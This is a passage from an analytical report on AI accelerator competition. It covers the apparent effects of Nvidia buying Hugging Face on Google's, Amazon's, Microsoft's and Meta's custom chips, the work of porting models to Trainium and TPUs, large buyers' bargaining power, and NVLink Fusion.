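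Huawei's work with Moxin Technology comes closer to what AMD wants from World Labs. Moxin trained, compressed and deployed its MoWorld model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and engineers from both companies tuned the model for those chips. According to Huxiu, MoWorld has about 14 billion parameters and can produce up to about 50 frames a second at 30% of the cost of a GPU system of similar scale. Huxiu does not name the GPU, so the saving could come partly from comparing Ascend with an old or expensive system. The partnership has shown that the model can suit an existing chip, but not yet that Moxin's researchers influenced the design of a new one.

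Huxiu sees an advantage in leaving the model teams independent. Researchers do not yet agree on how to build a world model, and a chipmaker can work with several teams trying different methods. AMD paid $8.2 billion for one team, whose work must now fit AMD's plans. Moore Threads could spread much smaller sums across ten partnerships and still learn what several kinds of model need. It would probably learn less from each team than an owner would, because independent teams can keep their failed experiments private.

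An independent team can also switch to another chipmaker. American export controls make this harder in China, where a team unhappy with Moore Threads cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips. It could turn to Huawei or rent computing abroad, but moving its code would still take months. Export controls don't protect a chipmaker in California from losing a laboratory this way, so it has a stronger reason to buy the laboratory outright.

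## Effects on companies that design their own chips

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta can resist pressure from a chipmaker far better than a start-up can. They design custom chips, employ people to write software for those chips, and buy so many accelerators that neither Nvidia nor AMD would want to upset them. But they still need Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators because their own chips meet only part of the demand. Google and Amazon have also begun offering their custom chips to outside buyers, many of whom get their models from Hugging Face.

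### What each company builds and buys

Google has gone furthest in selling its chips. Its cloud business had more than 100 significant TPU customers in October, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). The newest TPUs are the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. Google rents out TPUs in its cloud and now also installs whole TPU systems in customers' own data centres. It has signed up two other providers, Oracle and Crux AI. Cailian Press (2026), a Chinese financial news agency, reports that Oracle will be the first large cloud company besides Google to offer TPUs, starting in 2027.

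Amazon's chip business brings in more than $25 billion a year and is more than doubling each year, according to Chen (2026), in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*. That is about $6.3 billion a quarter, close to AMD's data centre revenue of $6.7 billion. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Amazon's includes Graviton, its ordinary server processor, and probably comes mostly from renting out chips.

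Amazon also buys Nvidia GPUs. Its cloud chief, Matt Garman, said on 1 December that it had the world's largest fleet of them and would add 2 million more over two years (Haranas's *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (2026)). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, Wallstreetcn reports. That is about 2.25 million a year. The additional Nvidia GPUs, averaging 1 million a year, would be a little under half, and Amazon's own Trainium chips would presumably make up most of the rest. This estimate is rough because it counts a large GPU and a smaller Trainium as one chip each, and because Amazon expects to spend more in 2027.

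Amazon expects the fourth generation of Trainium in the second half of 2027, with ten times the 4-bit arithmetic and five times the memory bandwidth of the current third generation. The previous year, it had aimed for six times and four times, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). Part of the improvement came from AI agents, which ran hundreds of power-saving experiments in under a week and made one important circuit 30% more efficient.

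Microsoft introduced its inference chip, Maia 200, in January 2026. It had installed the first ones near Des Moines, Iowa, and planned to use them for its own models and OpenAI's. It did not say how many it had. Meta said in March that it was running hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips, mainly to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Both companies still buy heavily from merchant chipmakers. In February, Nvidia announced that Meta would install millions of its GPUs, and a week later AMD announced a large agreement with Meta.

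OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, is already in InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, according to Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) in *AWS Challenger*. Anthropic does not appear to have its own chip in service. It runs its Claude models on TPUs, Trainium and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, which gives it some of the independence that its own chip would, without the cost of designing one.

Google and Amazon both invested in Hugging Face in 2023, so each stands to receive part of what Nvidia pays. Haranas's account of Google's October earnings call, eight weeks after the announcement, covers TPU sales at length but includes no comment on the purchase. There is little direct evidence of what the four companies think of the deals, so most conclusions about the effects on them are inferences from what they build and buy.

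### From a published model to a working service

A customer who wants to run a laboratory's open-weight model on Trainium would follow much the same steps as one who wants to run it on a TPU.

The parameter files are useless without code that describes the model's layers. Labs usually add this code to Transformers, a Hugging Face library that covers several hundred model designs. They often show Hugging Face's staff the model early so that the code is ready when the model is released. The code is ordinary PyTorch and does not depend on a particular chip, but its developers have often tested it only on Nvidia's GPUs.

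Next, Amazon's Neuron compiler turns the model's code into instructions for Trainium, as Google's XLA does for TPUs. Both work best when the size of every array is fixed in advance, but users send documents of all lengths. Engineers may therefore compile versions of the model for 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens, and pad each document to the next size up. A claims file of 5,300 tokens would use the 8,192 version, leaving 35% of the positions as padding. Good serving software can reduce this waste by packing several requests together. If the model includes an operation that the compiler doesn't support, an engineer has to rewrite that part.

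The model may now run, but slowly, until someone writes routines tuned to its unusual parts. Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, has several such parts. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion for each token. Its attention layers relate each token to others in the text. Three of every four cover only a limited distance back, so a general routine that compared each token with the whole document would discard much of its work. Another routine has to choose 8 of 256 groups of parameters for each token and fetch only those. Xie and colleagues call Ergo's design very conservative, so models with less conventional designs probably need more of this work.

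Engineers then test the model by running the same prompts on Trainium and on a GPU. The results rarely match exactly because the chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so the engineers check that the model does equally well on standard tests on both chips. Some faults appear only with very long documents or many users at once.

Finally, the model needs serving software such as vLLM. Amazon and Google each maintain a plug-in that connects vLLM to their chips.

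Hugging Face also helps developers run models on Amazon's and Google's chips. It works with Amazon on Optimum Neuron, a library that compiles Transformers models for Trainium and prepares them for use. Compiling a large model is slow, so Hugging Face keeps compiled versions of popular models on its site. Hugging Face and Google released a similar library, Optimum TPU, in 2024. They expanded their partnership in November 2025, promising better TPU support in Hugging Face's libraries and faster downloads for Google's cloud customers. If Nvidia completes the purchase, its employees will be writing software for the chips of two of its biggest competitors.

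### What a delay costs

If that work slowed down, new models would reach custom chips later. As an illustration, suppose people use a model for six months, or 26 weeks, before a better one replaces it, and support for Trainium arrives four weeks late:

share of useful life lost = weeks of delay ÷ weeks in use = 4 ÷ 26 = 15%

The cost also depends on when people use the model. The table keeps the same four-week delay but changes the pattern of use.

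| Use over the 26 weeks | Share of total use lost |
|---|---|
| Steady | 15% |
| Highest on the first day, then falling evenly to zero | 28% |
| Zero on the first day, then rising evenly | 2% |

Programmers often try a new model as soon as it comes out, so their case is closer to the second row. A hospital or an insurer may spend months testing a model before relying on it, so it would hardly notice the delay.

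Amazon's Trainium chips could run other models during those four weeks, so they would not sit idle. Customers who wanted the new model immediately would rent Nvidia GPUs instead, quite possibly from Amazon. In that case Amazon would still collect the rent, but would spend more of it on Nvidia's chips. Some of those customers would then stay on GPUs to avoid moving a working system.

AI tools may shorten such delays whoever owns Hugging Face. Under an agreement with AMD, Anthropic will use Claude to tune programs for AMD's GPUs and speed up the development of ROCm. Google and Amazon can use AI in the same way. If an AI agent can write and test in a day a routine that used to take an engineer three weeks, Hugging Face's help matters much less.

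### Which custom chips would suffer

Most custom chips do not depend heavily on Hugging Face, because they run models that their owners or a few large customers wrote. The last column of the table is an estimate based on each company's main uses for its chips.

| Company | Main work of its custom chips | Likely harm from slower support |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini, Claude and cloud customers' models | Small for Gemini, larger for customers who run open models |
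| Amazon | Claude and cloud customers' models | Moderate |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's models and its own | Small |
| Meta | Choosing posts and advertisements | Very small |

Even Amazon can manage without much help from Hugging Face. Chen and colleagues tested Trainium3 with vLLM, which Hugging Face does not control, by replaying real sessions with coding agents. Trainium3 performed better for its cost than every other accelerator they tested except Nvidia's newest, Vera Rubin, though the time it took to begin answering could still improve. The comparison uses the cost of owning and running the chips, so customers who rent them may not get the same value. Amazon's engineers also helped SemiAnalysis check its experiments. Even so, the result is good evidence that Trainium's software is no longer a serious obstacle to running a well-supported model.

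The risk will probably grow as Google and Amazon sell more chips to outsiders. Jassy plans to sell Trainium outside Amazon's cloud by the end of 2027. A bank with a few hundred Trainium chips in its own building will have fewer specialists than Amazon and is more likely to start from Hugging Face's libraries. Nvidia will also have more to gain from neglecting those libraries, because each TPU or Trainium chip the bank buys could cost it a GPU sale.

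### Suppliers that also publish models

Google and Amazon already compete with Nvidia in chips, and both also publish models. Owning Hugging Face would strengthen Nvidia's position in models, and AMD now has Atlas.

Google has the most to lose, because it charges for Gemini and Nvidia gives its models away. Amazon can profit from a supplier's free model by hosting it. Its Bedrock service, which offers many companies' models, already includes Nvidia's Nemotron family, according to IT168's *亚马逊云科技和英伟达扩大战略合作，共建下一代AI基础设施* (2026). Jassy expects six to eight models to be good enough for at least 95% of work within two or three years, and he expects most customers to use several of them (Millward, 2026, in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). If he is right, Amazon needs many models, including some from Nvidia, to run well on Trainium.

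Nvidia can make those models fit its own chips best without preventing their use on other chips. It publishes some of them in its own 4-bit number format. Amazon encodes 4-bit numbers in its own way, which 智东西 reports can reach 98% effective precision. Where the two formats differ, Amazon's engineers have to convert the model and test it again, while a customer with Nvidia's chips can use the published version directly.

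Google and Meta also have to consider how early they show Hugging Face their new open models. When Hugging Face was independent, its staff could prepare for a release with little risk that a competitor would learn about it. Under Nvidia, early access could help CUDA's engineers prepare weeks before everyone else. Google could withhold the model until release day, but then support in Transformers would arrive late for its own users. A contract that kept the information within a small team at Hugging Face would work better.

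Both companies have less reason to worry about AMD's purchase. World Labs works on 3D scenes, a small part of what their customers do with AI, and AMD has no model hub where it could promote Atlas.

### The case for paying for neutral software

Jassy has offered one reason to think that no owner can control AI software for long. He said people once expected Google's TensorFlow to become the dominant framework for writing models, but PyTorch is now much bigger. Google's ownership of TensorFlow did not keep developers from preferring PyTorch.

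PyTorch also had a corporate owner until 2022, when Meta, which created it, handed it to a foundation whose board includes AMD, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Meta sold no accelerators, so chipmakers had less reason to suspect it of favouring one of them. vLLM joined the same foundation in 2025. Shared governance makes both projects safer than Transformers for a company with custom chips, although Nvidia also has a board seat and contributes a lot of code.

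The cost would be trivial for companies of this size. Fifty engineers at $300,000 a year would cost $15 million, and Amazon, which expects to spend about $220 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, will spend that much roughly every 36 minutes. The bigger difficulty is that general improvements also benefit companies that pay nothing, so each company prefers to pay for work on its own chips and hopes that someone else will pay for the shared parts.

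Google and Meta had a joint project to make PyTorch run better on TPUs by December 2025, well before Nvidia's announcement. The purchase may lead them to spend more on it. Qualcomm's purchase of Modular gives them another reason to do so, because it leaves fewer independent companies to help with compilers.

Foundation ownership also gives Google and Amazon only limited protection. Several of vLLM's creators started a company, Inferact, in January 2026 and raised $150 million. If a chipmaker bought a company like that, it would employ many of the people who know the software best, as Nvidia now does with Slurm. The foundation would still own the project's name, but Google and Amazon would need their own engineers who knew vLLM well enough to take over its development.

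### What large buyers can demand

AMD's agreements with Meta and Anthropic give some idea of how much a chipmaker will offer a large customer. In February, Meta agreed to install up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, measured by the electricity they use. In return, AMD is adapting its MI450 chip to Meta's programs for the first gigawatt. AMD also gave Meta a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares (AMD, 2026). The first part takes effect once AMD has shipped the first gigawatt, and the rest as Meta's purchases grow to 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach certain levels, and Meta must meet technical and commercial targets before it can use the warrant.

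Meta's warrant is as large as OpenAI's. If Meta also pays only a nominal price for the shares, they would be worth about $88 billion at the $547 average used in the World Labs deal, or nearly $15 billion per gigawatt if spread evenly over 6 gigawatts. AMD surely did not plan to give away this much. Its share price nearly tripled between January and late September, and the full warrant would have been worth about $35 billion at the January price. Even $35 billion is a very large discount, and AMD's other shareholders bear the cost.

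Anthropic got different terms in July, when it agreed to install up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, starting in the first half of 2027. AMD's announcement (2026) does not mention a warrant. AMD instead committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and said it would use Claude widely in its own engineering. AMD will receive Anthropic shares in return, so the investment is closer to financing than to a discount. Anthropic's order is at most a third of Meta's, and AMD already had OpenAI and Meta as customers by July, so it may have had less need to pay for another.

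Amazon's orders give it similar power over Nvidia. Its 2 million GPUs would cost $60 billion at about $30,000 each, though Amazon probably pays less. In the hypothetical steering example from the discussion of competition law, Nvidia gained $60 million a year, or $120 million over two years, by quietly favouring its own chips on Hugging Face. Nvidia earns about $22,500 on each GPU, so it would lose that gain if Amazon cut its order by about 5,300 GPUs, less than 0.3% of the total.

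Amazon could make such a threat, but the threat would be weaker during a shortage, when Nvidia could sell the same GPUs to someone else. Amazon's customers also ask for Nvidia's chips by name. The threat will become more credible as supply improves and Trainium runs more models. Nvidia has other reasons to keep the hub open. Free models bring it customers, and developers would resent an obvious attempt to shut out TPUs.

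Buyers this large are likely to protect themselves first. Amazon could ask Nvidia to promise that Hugging Face will keep supporting Trainium, and Google could ask the same for TPUs. A start-up with a new accelerator has no Nvidia orders to withhold. Regulators would need to include such companies in any conditions they set, because Nvidia's contracts with its largest customers probably won't protect them.

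### NVLink Fusion

Nvidia can also make money from custom chips. NVLink is the fast connection that lets Nvidia's GPUs in a rack share data almost as if they were one large chip. In 2025 Nvidia began offering a version called NVLink Fusion to other chip designers. A designer adds an NVLink circuit to its own chip so that the chip can exchange data with others through Nvidia's switches. A company can then use the same basic rack design for custom chips and GPUs, and Nvidia sells some of the parts in both kinds of rack.

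Amazon said in December 2025 that its next Trainium chip would support NVLink Fusion. It expanded its plans to use Nvidia technology on 27 August 2026, in the same announcement as the order for 2 million GPUs. IT168 reports that Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design group, will also use NVHBM, Nvidia's new custom memory technology, to give Trainium faster memory that uses less power.

Nvidia would earn something from each Trainium chip that used its technology, so it has a reason to want Trainium to succeed. It would still prefer to sell Amazon a GPU, which would earn it much more. By working on the connection and the memory, Nvidia's engineers also learn about future Trainium chips long before customers do.

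Amazon evidently accepts that risk. The press was already discussing a sale of Hugging Face to Nvidia by the day of the August announcement. Amazon must have begun negotiating with Nvidia well before then, so the timing is weak evidence that Amazon was relaxed about the purchase. But the announcement suggests that Amazon expects to remain both a customer and a competitor of Nvidia for years.

Amazon has kept NeuronLink, its own alternative to Nvidia's NVLink Fusion for connecting chips. It is doubling NeuronLink's bandwidth for Trainium4 and will be able to link up to 1,152 of the chips, according to 智东西. If Nvidia raised the price of NVLink Fusion, Amazon could build more racks with NeuronLink. Amazon would have less room to bargain over NVHBM once it had designed a chip around that memory, because changing it could mean redesigning part of the chip.
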